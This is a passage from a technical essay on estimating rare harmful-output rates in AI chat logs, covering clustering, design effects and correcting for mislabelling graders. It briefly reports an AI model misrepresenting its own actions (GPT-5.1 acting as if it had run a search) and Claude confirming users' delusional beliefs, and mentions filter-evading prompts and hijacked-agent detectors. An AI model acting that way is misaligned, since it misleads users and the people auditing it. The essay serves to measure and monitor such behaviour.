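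There is little evidence on the automated audit's recall. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, based on one relatively common behaviour. Calculator hacking occurred at 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, about 12 times the threshold. A better test would plant known failures of several kinds in the sample at rates near the threshold and count how many the audit finds.

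The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type. If the assumptions hold, this rules out any single new type that occurs in 2.86 or more of every 100,000 turns, but the combined rate of new types could be higher. Ten types just below that threshold would together occur in almost 29 of every 100,000 turns.

A sample with zero events also doesn't rule out much rarer failures that could be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of 1 million would probably miss. A sample that size has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case, and by the rule of three, it would take about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling conversations where failure is more likely, then correcting the estimate afterwards.

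## When harmful outputs cluster by user, conversation or prompt

The binomial and Poisson formulas assume that turns are independent, meaning that finding one harmful turn does not change the chance that another turn in the sample is harmful. Chat traffic often violates this assumption. A user may reword a request until the assistant complies, and then keep asking. A long conversation that has reached a dangerous subject tends to stay on it. A prompt that gets past the filters can spread through a forum until hundreds of people have used it.

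An exact interval that assumes independent turns loses its coverage guarantee when harmful turns cluster by user. For example, if an auditor samples users at random and reads all their turns, the sample might contain on average 6 affected users, meaning users with at least one harmful turn. If each affected user has exactly 5 harmful turns, the expected count of harmful turns is 30. The nominal 95% interval contains 30 only when the sample has between 4 and 8 affected users, so its actual coverage is 70%. Three affected users give 15 harmful turns and an interval that ends at 24.7, while nine give 45 harmful turns and an interval that starts at 32.8.

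### Single turns or whole users

How much clustering matters depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Suppose the log holds 100 million turns and the auditor draws 200,000 of them at random, or one in 500. Even if one user has 20 harmful turns in the log, the chance that the sample contains two or more of them is below 0.1%. The auditor needs no correction for clustering when estimating the harmful share of the log, because the hypergeometric formula depends on how many harmful turns the log contains, not on who received them. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT turns uniformly, so retries by a single user should hardly affect their error bars.

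Clustering becomes a problem when the auditor draws whole conversations or users and labels every turn in them, because a single draw can then add a dozen harmful turns to the count. This approach saves effort, since a grader often has to read the earlier turns for context anyway.

Clustering is a problem for the ordinary exact interval when the unit sampled differs from the unit counted. An auditor who samples conversations and reports the share with at least one harmful turn can use that interval, however many harmful turns each conversation contains.

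### The design effect

The design effect is the variance of the estimated rate under the actual sampling scheme, divided by the variance it would have if all N turns were independent. Let every cluster (a user, say) contribute c turns, and let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two turns in the same cluster, where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Each label has variance p(1 − p), and each of the c(c − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the cluster's count is therefore

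c · p(1 − p) + c(c − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = c · p(1 − p) · [1 + (c − 1)ρ]

Independent turns would give c · p(1 − p), so

design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is N divided by the design effect. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the size of a simple random sample that would give an interval of the same width, provided the samples are large.

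When harm is rare, ρ is approximately the chance that a second turn from a cluster is harmful, given that the first one is. If an auditor reads ten turns in each of 20,000 conversations and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 200,000 turns give about as much information as 71,000 independent ones. A weak correlation also matters if the clusters are large. If ρ is 0.01, sampling agent sessions of 500 steps gives a design effect of about 6.

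This reading of ρ leads to a simpler formula. The product (c − 1)ρ is the average number of other harmful turns in the same cluster as a given harmful turn, so the design effect is 1 plus the average number of companions. If m is the number of harmful turns in each cluster, the auditor can estimate it as

design effect ≈ Σm² / Σm

Clusters without harmful turns add nothing to either sum, and the formula still works when clusters differ in size.

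An auditor who draws single turns to estimate the system's underlying rate, rather than the harmful share of one month's log, may still need to allow for clustering. If the whole log has a design effect of D and the auditor samples a fraction f of it, each companion of a sampled harmful turn enters the sample with probability f, so the sample's design effect is 1 + f(D − 1). With D = 9 and one turn in 500 sampled, it is 1.016, which the auditor can ignore. A popular prompt can have a larger effect. Suppose a log of 100 million turns contains 1,500 harmful ones, 500 of them produced by a single copied prompt. Even if the other 1,000 are independent, D is about 167, and the sample's design effect at the same sampling rate is 1.33. If the auditor reads half of a small pilot log, even D = 9 gives a design effect of 5.

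Replies also cluster by prompt when a test sends the same prompt many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sampled replies to about 90 prompts based on a public safety benchmark and treated each reply as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and notes that the replies could be correlated, for example because of shared serving conditions, and that the estimates could then understate the uncertainty.

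Even if nothing of that kind happens, the prompts still differ in how often they elicit harm. This doesn't affect the interval for one prompt's failure rate, but for a claim about the wider class of prompts that the 90 represent, each further round of replies adds less information. With T prompts and c replies to each, the effective sample size is Tc/(1 + (c − 1)ρ), which can never exceed T/ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the effective sample size for 90 prompts could never exceed 900, however often the evaluator repeated them.

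### Thirty harmful turns from six users

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 users at random, reads 20 turns from each, and finds 30 harmful turns among the 200,000. The estimated rate is 15 per 100,000 turns. The exact interval for 30 independent events is 20.2 to 42.8, or 10 to 21 per 100,000 turns.

All 30 harmful turns came from 6 users. Because the auditor drew the users independently, the exact interval for the number of affected users is valid. It runs from 2.2 to 13.1, or 22 to 131 per 100,000 users. If each affected user has 5 harmful turns, the interval for harmful turns is 11.0 to 65.3, or 5.5 to 33 per 100,000 turns, which is 2.4 times as wide as the naive interval. The design effect is 5, so the 30 turns give as much information as 6 independent events.

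Real counts are unlikely to be so even. If the six users had 14, 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1 harmful turns, Σm² would be 270 and the design effect 9. The 30 turns would carry only as much information as 3.3 independent events, which is fewer than the number of affected users. The number is this low because the total depends heavily on whether the sample includes the user with 14 harmful turns.

Sample size planning needs the same adjustment. A relative margin of 0.4 requires 24 independent events under the Wald rule, so with a design effect of 5 the auditor has to plan for 120 harmful turns.

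### One turn per user

The auditor could restore independence by keeping one random turn from each of the 10,000 users, but on average only 1.5 of the 30 harmful turns would remain. If the six users had 5 harmful turns each, 18% of draws would contain none. An auditor who kept 2 harmful turns would get an exact interval from 2.4 to 72 per 100,000 turns, much wider than the interval based on affected users.

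Sampling one turn per user can also change the quantity being estimated. A user who sends 500 messages counts as much as one who sends 5, so the result is an average over users instead of turns. Weighting each turn by its user's total corrects this, but unequal weights also increase the variance. It is usually better to draw individual turns from the whole log, even though the grader must then be shown the conversation preceding each one.

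### Robust standard errors and resampling users

A cluster-robust standard error keeps all the turns and estimates the extra variance from the data. Bowyer and colleagues describe a version that Miller proposed in 2024 for benchmarks with several questions about one passage. It adds to the usual squared standard error a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/N²) · Σ (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ), summing over ordered pairs i ≠ j within each cluster

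Here y is the label and ȳ is the overall average. When harm is rare, the standard error of the count reduces to √Σm², where m is the number of harmful turns from each user. For six users with 5 harmful turns each, the standard error is √150 = 12.2, and the 95% interval runs from 6 to 54 events. For the uneven counts, the standard error is √270 = 16.4, and the interval runs from −2 to 62.

The lower limit is negative because this is still a Wald interval. It corrects for clustering but remains unreliable at small counts. When every affected user has the same number of harmful turns, its coverage equals that of the ordinary Wald interval for the number of affected users, which is 79.7% when the sample contains an average of 3 affected users.

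The clustered bootstrap resamples users. The auditor draws 10,000 users with replacement from the 10,000 in the sample, recounts the harmful outputs, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the counts. Each affected user appears in a resample once on average, but may appear twice or not at all. This gives an interval of 10 to 55 events for the even counts and 4 to 67 for the uneven counts. As with the Wald interval, a low count makes the spread of the resampled counts too small, so the upper limits are too low.

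Both methods can fail badly when a few heavy users account for most of the harm. Suppose samples contain on average 5 light users with 1 harmful turn each and 1 heavy user with 25. The expected count is again 30, but 37% of samples contain no heavy user. Those samples typically show about 5 harmful turns from 5 different users, with no sign of clustering. The robust interval for 5 such turns ends at 9.4, and the bootstrap cannot resample a heavy user the auditor never drew. Coverage of the robust interval is therefore about 63%. A sample of 10,000 users doesn't help, because nearly all of them provide no information about how harmful turns cluster.

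### Models with a separate rate for each user

In a beta-binomial model, each user has their own probability of harm, drawn from a Beta distribution. Given that probability, the user's turns are independent. Bowyer and colleagues, who use the model for clustered questions, draw each probability from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where θ is the overall rate. When d is small, the probabilities vary widely between users. The within-cluster correlation ρ is 1/(d + 1), so it is 0.5 when d = 1.

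In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, neither the ordinary nor the cluster-robust interval had the right coverage. Only the Bayesian interval from the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size, among the methods they compared. The test favoured that method because they generated the data from the model and priors it assumes. In further tests with mismatched priors, however, Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation.

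Their computation can't be applied directly to rare harms. It draws candidate values of θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and weights each by how well it fits the data. Of 10,000 such draws, only about 6 would fall below 60 per 100,000, the range that matters in the example, and that is too few to build a useful interval. An auditor needs a prior that puts more weight near zero, or a different sampling algorithm. The result will then depend on that prior, because six affected users provide little information about d.

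The negative binomial model does the same for events without a fixed number of trials, such as unauthorised actions per agent. It replaces the Poisson variance μ with μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean count per user or agent and a small r means strong clustering. The design effect is 1 + μ/r. When fitted to the example's design effect of 9, the model implies that about 40% of affected users have exactly one harmful turn. In the uneven sample, one of the six affected users did, but six users are too few to count as evidence against the model. The upper limit depends on how many users with 50 or 100 harmful turns the model predicts, and six users are also too few to check that.

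### Clopper-Pearson with an effective sample size

*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) adapts the exact interval to surveys. Analysts had been using normal approximations for survey data even when counts were very small. In limited simulations, the adapted interval had better coverage than the normal, logit and Poisson alternatives. Graubard and Korn applied it to the prevalence of HIV and of cocaine use in American health surveys.

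SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* sets out the calculation. The analyst first estimates the design effect and divides N by it to get the effective sample size n_e. An adjustment then allows for uncertainty about the variance:

n_e* = n_e · (t(N − 1) / t(df))²

Here t(·) is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with the given degrees of freedom, and df is the number of sampled clusters minus the number of strata (the groups, if any, from which the analyst samples separately). If n_e* exceeds N, the analyst sets it to N. The analyst then applies the ordinary Clopper-Pearson formula with sample size n_e* and count n_e* · p̂, which need not be a whole number.

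For the uneven counts, the effective sample size is 200,000/9, or about 22,200, and the effective count is 3.33. The confidence limits are 0.77 and 9.27 effective events. Multiplying by 9 gives 6.9 and 83.4 harmful turns, or 3.5 to 42 per 100,000 turns.

| Method | 5 harmful turns from each user | 14, 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, assuming independent turns | 20 to 43 | 20 to 43 |
| Cluster-robust Wald | 6 to 54 | −2 to 62 |
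| Bootstrap of users | 10 to 55 | 4 to 67 |
| Clopper-Pearson, effective sample size | 11 to 65 | 7 to 83 |

The degrees-of-freedom adjustment has no effect here. With 10,000 users and no strata, df is 9,999 and the two t quantiles are equal, even though only 6 users determine the variance estimate. Setting df to 5 would widen the interval to about 3 to 110 events. This is a rough sensitivity check with no guarantee, but it better reflects how little information six users provide.

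Franco and colleagues tested intervals of this type on simulated surveys, drawing 10,000 samples for each of 648 combinations of settings. When they supplied the true design effect, serious undercoverage was rare for every method except Wald. When they estimated it from the sample in the usual way, every method could fall short of nominal coverage, mainly because the estimate was uncertain. Assuming the same ρ throughout the population improved coverage by making the estimate more stable, and widened the intervals by 6.9% on average. Even then, Clopper-Pearson fell short by up to 1.5 percentage points with clusters of 7 and ρ = 0.25, where coverage was worst. The researchers recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior for general use, and Clopper-Pearson only when conservative coverage is the priority, as it often is in a safety claim.

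Their surveys resemble a harm audit more than the rates of 5% to 30% suggest, because samples of 30 to 280 gave expected counts of 1.5 to 84. But the clustering was much milder. A cluster of 7 with ρ = 0.25 has a design effect of 2.5, compared with 5 or 9 in the example. Their improved estimate also became less reliable as the outcome became rarer. In samples of 200 with the strongest clustering, the estimated effective sample size was about right at a rate of 30%, but 10% too large at 20% and 33% too large at 10%. With heavier clusters, the coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals will probably fall more than 1.5 percentage points below the nominal level.

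Franco and colleagues also set aside every sample whose estimated variance was zero, which includes all samples without events. According to the manual page for `svyciprop`, a function in R's survey package, none of the function's methods works when the observed proportion is exactly 0. An auditor who finds no harmful turns therefore has to take the design effect from elsewhere. If data from earlier months suggest a design effect of 5, the one-sided upper limit for 200,000 clean turns rises from 1.5 to 7.5 per 100,000. Without assuming anything about clustering, the auditor can still say that fewer than about 30 in 100,000 users are affected.

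### Checking a sample for clusters

If the 30 harmful turns in the example had fallen at random among 10,000 users with 20 turns each, the chance that any user had more than one would be about 4%. Even one user with two harmful turns is therefore a reason to look for clustering, and an auditor should report the number of affected users alongside the number of harmful turns.

The estimate is fragile when one cluster supplies a large share of the harmful turns. In the uneven sample, one user supplied 14 of the 30, or 47%. Without that user, the rate falls from 15 to 8 per 100,000 and the estimated design effect from 9 to 4.6. The auditor can also compare the variance of harmful turns per user with the mean. For a rare Poisson count the two are nearly equal, but here the variance is 0.027 and the mean is 0.003. Their ratio is 9, the same as Σm²/Σm. A ratio near 1 is only weak evidence that harmful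 turns don't cluster, because samples that miss every heavy user also have a ratio near 1.

The auditor should repeat these checks for conversations and for near-identical prompts. Suppose the users with 7, 4, 2 and 2 harmful turns had all pasted the same prompt. Treating these users as one cluster raises the design effect to 14 and lowers the effective count to about 2. This larger correction applies when estimating the system's underlying rate, because the four users share a cause that might not recur. Users remain the right clusters for estimating the share of past traffic that was harmful, because the auditor sampled users, not prompts.

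OpenAI's rates for possible psychosis or mania give indirect evidence of clustering in real traffic, although they concern the users' state and the message rate is heavily rounded. The user rate was 7 times the message rate, so if active users averaged 70 messages a week, flagged users would average 10 flagged messages. The design effect for a sample of whole users would then be at least 10, since Σm²/Σm, where m is a user's number of flagged messages, is never smaller than the average of m among flagged users. If active users averaged 14 messages a week, the minimum would be 2. Readers could calculate this minimum if OpenAI published the average number of messages per user next to the two rates.

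## Correcting for a grader that mislabels outputs

The intervals so far assume that the grader's labels are correct. When harmful outputs are rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false flags than true ones, so an interval computed from the flags describes the flag rate rather than the rate of harmful outputs.

A grader can make two kinds of error, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, which equals one minus the specificity.

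### More false flags than true ones

Suppose 20 of 200,000 sampled turns are harmful, a rate of 10 per 100,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. It flags about 16 of the 20 harmful turns. It also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the 199,980 harmless turns, or about 20. The auditor sees about 36 flags, a rate of 18 per 100,000, and about 56% of those flags are wrong.

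The exact 95% interval for 36 events is 25.2 to 49.8, or 12.6 to 24.9 per 100,000 turns, which excludes the true rate of 10. Over repeated samples, the interval would contain the true rate only about 14% of the time. Reading ten times as many turns would reduce the coverage to almost zero, because the interval would narrow around 18 per 100,000.

The grader's high overall accuracy is misleading. It mislabels only 24 of the 200,000 turns, but a grader that never flagged anything would mislabel only the 20 harmful ones.

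At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views that go to content breaking the company's rules, using a language model as the grader. They show that for a rare violation with rate p, sensitivity Se and false-positive rate f, the relative error of the flag rate is approximately

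f/p − (1 − Se + f)

In the example this is 1 − 0.2, so the flag rate is 80% too high. Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false flags can raise it many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping its sensitivity at or above a set minimum.

The correction can be tiny when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of add-on skills for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and correcting for both raised the estimate only to 26.5%. When harmful outputs are rare, a grader with the same accuracy would produce about 11,600 false flags in the auditor's 200,000 turns.

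### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flag rate q is the sum of true flags and false flags, each as a share of all items:

q = Se · p + f · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f)/(Se − f)

The denominator equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, because f is one minus the specificity. For rare harms, it is almost equal to the sensitivity. The auditor subtracts the 20 expected false flags from the 36 flags and divides the result by the sensitivity of 0.8, which gives (36 − 20)/0.8 = 20 harmful turns.

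If the auditor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the same formula would convert the interval's limits of 25.2 and 49.8 flags to 6.5 and 37.3 harmful turns, or 3.3 to 18.7 per 100,000. A perfect grader that found all 20 harmful turns would give a narrower interval, from 6.1 to 15.4 per 100,000. The correction subtracts the average number of false flags but leaves their random variation in the interval.

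*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.8, which is large enough to avoid that problem, but the corrected rate is still sensitive to the false-positive rate because the numerator is the difference between two small rates. The corrected rate would be zero if the false-positive rate were 18 per 100,000 instead of 10, and 22.5 per 100,000 if there were no false positives.

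### How many harmless items it takes to measure specificity

In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. When harm is rare, the variance of the corrected number of harmful turns is approximately

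[Nq + N²f/m₀ + (Np)² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / Se²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets come from sampling the turns, estimating the specificity and estimating the sensitivity. The table gives their sizes in the example, with 100 harmful calibration items.

| Harmless items in the calibration set | Sampling term | Specificity term | Sensitivity term | Standard error, in harmful turns |
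|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 400 | 0.6 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 40 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 36 | 4 | 0.6 | 8 |

With 10,000 harmless items, the standard error is larger than the 20 harmful turns the auditor is trying to count. The specificity term falls to the size of the sampling term only at about 111,000 harmless items. People labelling that many random turns would find about 11 harmful ones, so the auditor would hardly need the grader.

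Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed calibration budget between harmless and harmful items. In the example, the rule gives about 120 harmless items for each harmful one, whereas directly minimising the variance above gives about 250.

Verifying a lower false-positive rate takes a larger calibration set. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless items without a single false flag. The people labeling those items would also have to make almost no mistakes, because any harmful item that they labeled harmless and the grader flagged would count as a false flag. Having people review the 36 flagged turns takes far less work, but it does not measure how many harmful turns the grader missed.

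An auditor needs evidence about the grader's specificity to set a lower limit above zero on the harmful rate, but not to set an upper limit, because false flags can only raise the flag rate. To get the upper limit, the auditor can treat every flag as correct and divide the flags' upper limit by the sensitivity's lower limit. If the grader flagged 80 of 100 harmful calibration items, the exact lower limit for its sensitivity is 70.8%. The upper limit is then 49.8/0.708 = 70 harmful turns, or 35 per 100,000. Each of the two limits is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined upper limit holds at least 95% of the time.

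Sensitivity is essential, however, when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model grader that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If the sensitivity were known to be 20%, zero flags in 200,000 turns would give an upper limit of 7.5 per 100,000, five times the limit for a perfect grader. The paper's figure of a fifth can't be used as the sensitivity in this calculation, because it is a share of failure patterns and the flag rate is based on turns.

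### Intervals that include the grader's uncertainty

The simplest approach is to estimate the specificity, treat the estimate as exact, and convert the confidence limits for the flag rate into limits for the true rate. In the example, with 10,000 harmless calibration items, the expected number of false flags is one, but 37% of calibration sets contain none and 26% contain two or more. In those cases, the auditor subtracts either no false flags or at least 40, when the right number is 20. Even if the sensitivity is known, the resulting 95% interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time.

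In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) found strong undercoverage for intervals of this kind in simulated disease surveys. A Bayesian model and a method by Lang and Reiczigel performed well.

Lee and colleagues adapt the Lang-Reiczigel interval, an adjusted Wald interval based on the variance above, for language-model graders. Before computing it, the auditor adds one correct and one incorrect label to each half of the calibration set, and about two flags to the sample. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes the same method for antibody surveys.

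The Bayesian model of Flor and colleagues uses a uniform prior for the harm rate and Beta distributions, based on the calibration data, for the sensitivity and specificity. It then finds the combinations of all three that fit the flags. The next table shows the results of both methods for 36 flags in 200,000 turns, where the grader flagged 80 of 100 harmful calibration items. The Bayesian intervals are the central 95% of the posterior.

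| Harmless calibration items | False flags among them | Lang-Reiczigel, per 100,000 | Bayesian, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 143 | 0.6 to 27 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 to 34 | 0.6 to 24 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 to 21 | 1 to 21 |
| 300,000 | 30 | 2 to 20 | 2 to 20 |

The Lang-Reiczigel limit of 143 is far too high, since treating every flag as correct gave a limit of only 35. The added incorrect label causes this. One extra false flag among 1,000 harmless items corresponds to 200 false flags in the auditor's sample, which has only 36 flags in total. The formula doesn't account for the fact that false flags can't outnumber all flags. The Bayesian model includes this constraint, so it gives a sensible upper limit even with little calibration data.

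With 1,000 or 10,000 harmless items, the data are compatible with all 36 flags being false, and the lower limit of 0.6 comes from the uniform prior. An auditor should therefore not cite that limit as evidence that any harm occurred.

Both methods at least allow for errors that the calibration set did not contain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) instead simulates new calibration results from the observed error rates, 9 misses among 70 positive cases and 3 false flags among 94 negative ones. This works when the calibration set contains errors, but if it had no false flags, every simulated set would also have none, and the interval would leave out the uncertainty about specificity. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from Beta distributions with a Jeffreys prior. It concludes that its 48 calibration items per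 condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subset of the items, and the auditor subtracts the average error the grader made on that subset:

estimate = flag rate in the full sample − (flag rate − human-labelled rate in the subset)

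Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples. But for rare harms, PPI can be less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. If people label 10,000 random turns in the example, their labels alone give a standard error of 10 per 100,000, while PPI gives 11.4 per 100,000 by the paper's formula.

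The PPI correction replaces random variation in the number of harmful items with random variation in the grader's errors, which are more common than harm here. When the full sample is very large, PPI gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if more than half of the grader's flags are correct.

PPI++ refines this method by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. When harms are rare and the sample is very large, the best weight is approximately the share of flags that are correct, here 44%. The standard error falls to 8.1 per 100,000, about the same as if people labelled 15,000 turns without a grader. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, under their assumptions, no method is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight.

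These results require a labelled subset with many harmful items, but 10,000 random turns contain only one on average. In 30% of random subsets of this size, the grader and the human labellers agree on every turn. PPI then makes no correction, so the estimate stays at the original 18 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 24 that excludes the true rate.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that applies PPI to evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The package requires at least 15 human labels to compute statistics. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw grader scores even when the grader agrees closely with people, and the example above supports that warning. But the 15-label minimum is too low for logs in which harmful outputs are rare. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a random subset of 15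 turns has a 0.15% chance of containing a harmful one.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate together with the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates, using constrained maximum likelihood on a small human-labelled set and a much larger grader-labelled one. For a rare harm, an upper limit on the false-positive rate helps only if it is about as small as the harm rate. For example, if the grader flags only 0.018% of turns, knowing that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them adds nothing.

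None of the main simulation studies was designed for rates below 1 in 1,000. Lee and colleagues tested rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, with a specificity of 70%, and found coverage close to 95%. Chen and colleagues tested rates from 10% to 90%. Flor and colleagues drew 1,000 rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, so on average only one would have been below 1 in 1,000. Good coverage in these studies is therefore weak evidence about deployment logs, where harmful outputs are rare. In the example with 10,000 harmless calibration items, the Lang-Reiczigel interval contains the true rate more than 99% of the time, but only because its lower limit is almost always zero.

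### Calibration on a balanced test set

Developers often measure a grader's accuracy on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. Sensitivity is easier to estimate on such a set than on random traffic, which contains very few harmful items. But some corrections assume that the test set has the same share of harmful items as the traffic.

PPI can overestimate the harmful rate when the labeled set is balanced and harmful turns are rare in the logs. Suppose the set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, and the grader flags 400 of the harmful ones and none of the others. It flags 40% of a set that is 50% harmful, so PPI adds 10 percentage points to the flag rate in the logs. The auditor would report that about 10% of turns are harmful, a thousand times the true rate.

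The Rogan-Gladen estimate avoids this error because it uses the grader's accuracy on harmful and harmless items separately. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half of the test items were positive and the share of positives in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. When the two shares differed, PPI and two other estimators became biased, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate did not.

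The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the test set and the deployment logs. This is doubtful when the harmless items in the test set differ from ordinary traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector flagged 11.8% of benign agent runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs chosen because they are difficult to classify. A test set full of such cases would make the false-positive rate look too high, and the auditor would subtract too many flags. A test set of obviously harmless requests would have the opposite effect. Blatantly harmful examples would make the grader's sensitivity look higher than it is in real conversations.

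Dobi and colleagues therefore use the same random sampling scheme for their validation items as for the items they measure. They normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flag rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is more than half the flag rate. At a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 and a sensitivity of 80%, the grader would need a specificity above 99.999% to bring that share below a tenth.

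They also treat sudden increases as suspect until someone has checked the labels. They report that false positives at Pinterest are rarely innocuous and mostly come close to what the rules forbid. An inflated rate therefore still gives some information about what users see, though it doesn't measure how often content breaks the written rules.

The same question applies to the smallest rates in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they caution that the graders may be imperfect. If GPT-5.1 produced no extremist output, a grader with a specificity of 99.998% would still flag 2.0 turns per 100,000 for extremism, which is the rate reported for that model.

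### Rare harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations has so many events that the choice of interval formula hardly matters, so grader error is the main uncertainty. They rated each conversation none, mild, moderate or severe for several risks. Severe potential for reality distortion means, for example, that Claude confirmed a user's delusional beliefs. Severe potential for action distortion means a user handed over many personal decisions to Claude.

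Anthropic's summary of the study reports rates of roughly 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 6,000 conversations for these severe cases. If the grader had rated all 1,499,397 sampled conversations, those rates would correspond to about 1,150 and 250 events.

| Method | Reality distortion, per 100,000 | Action distortion, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 72.3 to 81.1 | 14.6 to 18.7 |
| Wilson | 72.4 to 81.3 | 14.7 to 18.9 |
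| Clopper-Pearson | 72.3 to 81.3 | 14.7 to 18.9 |

The paper uses Wilson intervals for its charts of these rates.

The main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, rated only 110,233 of the conversations, because a cheaper screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had already removed the rest. To test the screener, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screener dropped 11.7% of those that the main grader rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it dropped the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion from ordinary traffic, the rate would rise from 76 to about 86 per 100,000, outside all three intervals.

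That share may not carry over, though. The screener kept 22% of conversations with user feedback but only 7% of ordinary traffic, so the two groups differ.

To validate the main grader, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations, also from user feedback, on seven scales. The researchers oversampled conversations that an early version of the grader had rated severe. Across the 350 labels, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

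These figures don't give the sensitivity or specificity for severe cases. Even if all 50 conversations had been non-severe and the grader had rated none of them severe, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 6%, or 80 times the rate of severe reality distortion. The flag rate gives a much tighter limit of about 81 per 100,000, but every flag could still be false.

The next table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to 76 flags per 100,000 under several assumptions. None of these error rates comes from the study.

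| False positives per 100,000 | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 95 | 76 |
| 10 | 132 | 82 | 66 |
| 50 | 52 | 32 | 26 |

The corrected rates range from 26 to 152 per 100,000, whereas sampling error alone would give a range of 72 to 81.

Agreement within one level is particularly uninformative here, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Anthropic's chart shows moderate action distortion potential in about 1 in 113 conversations, roughly 50 times the rate of severe cases. If the grader rated just 1% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe rate. The researchers also found action distortion harder to classify than most of the other scales.

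They had even less validation data for conversations in which distortion seemed to have already affected the user. For these, they refined the grader's instructions until its labels matched their own on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a grader prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations when they searched the larger dataset.

This argument shows that the false-positive rate is low in absolute terms, but not that it is low compared with the rate of harm. A false-positive rate of 0.018% would explain every conversation in which the grader labeled users as having acted against their own values.

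Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes misclassifies conversations and say their results are not high-precision estimates. The study's privacy rules allowed only automated classifiers to process individual transcripts, so people could not check the grader by reading a random sample of the roughly 1,150 conversations rated severe for reality distortion.

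## Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

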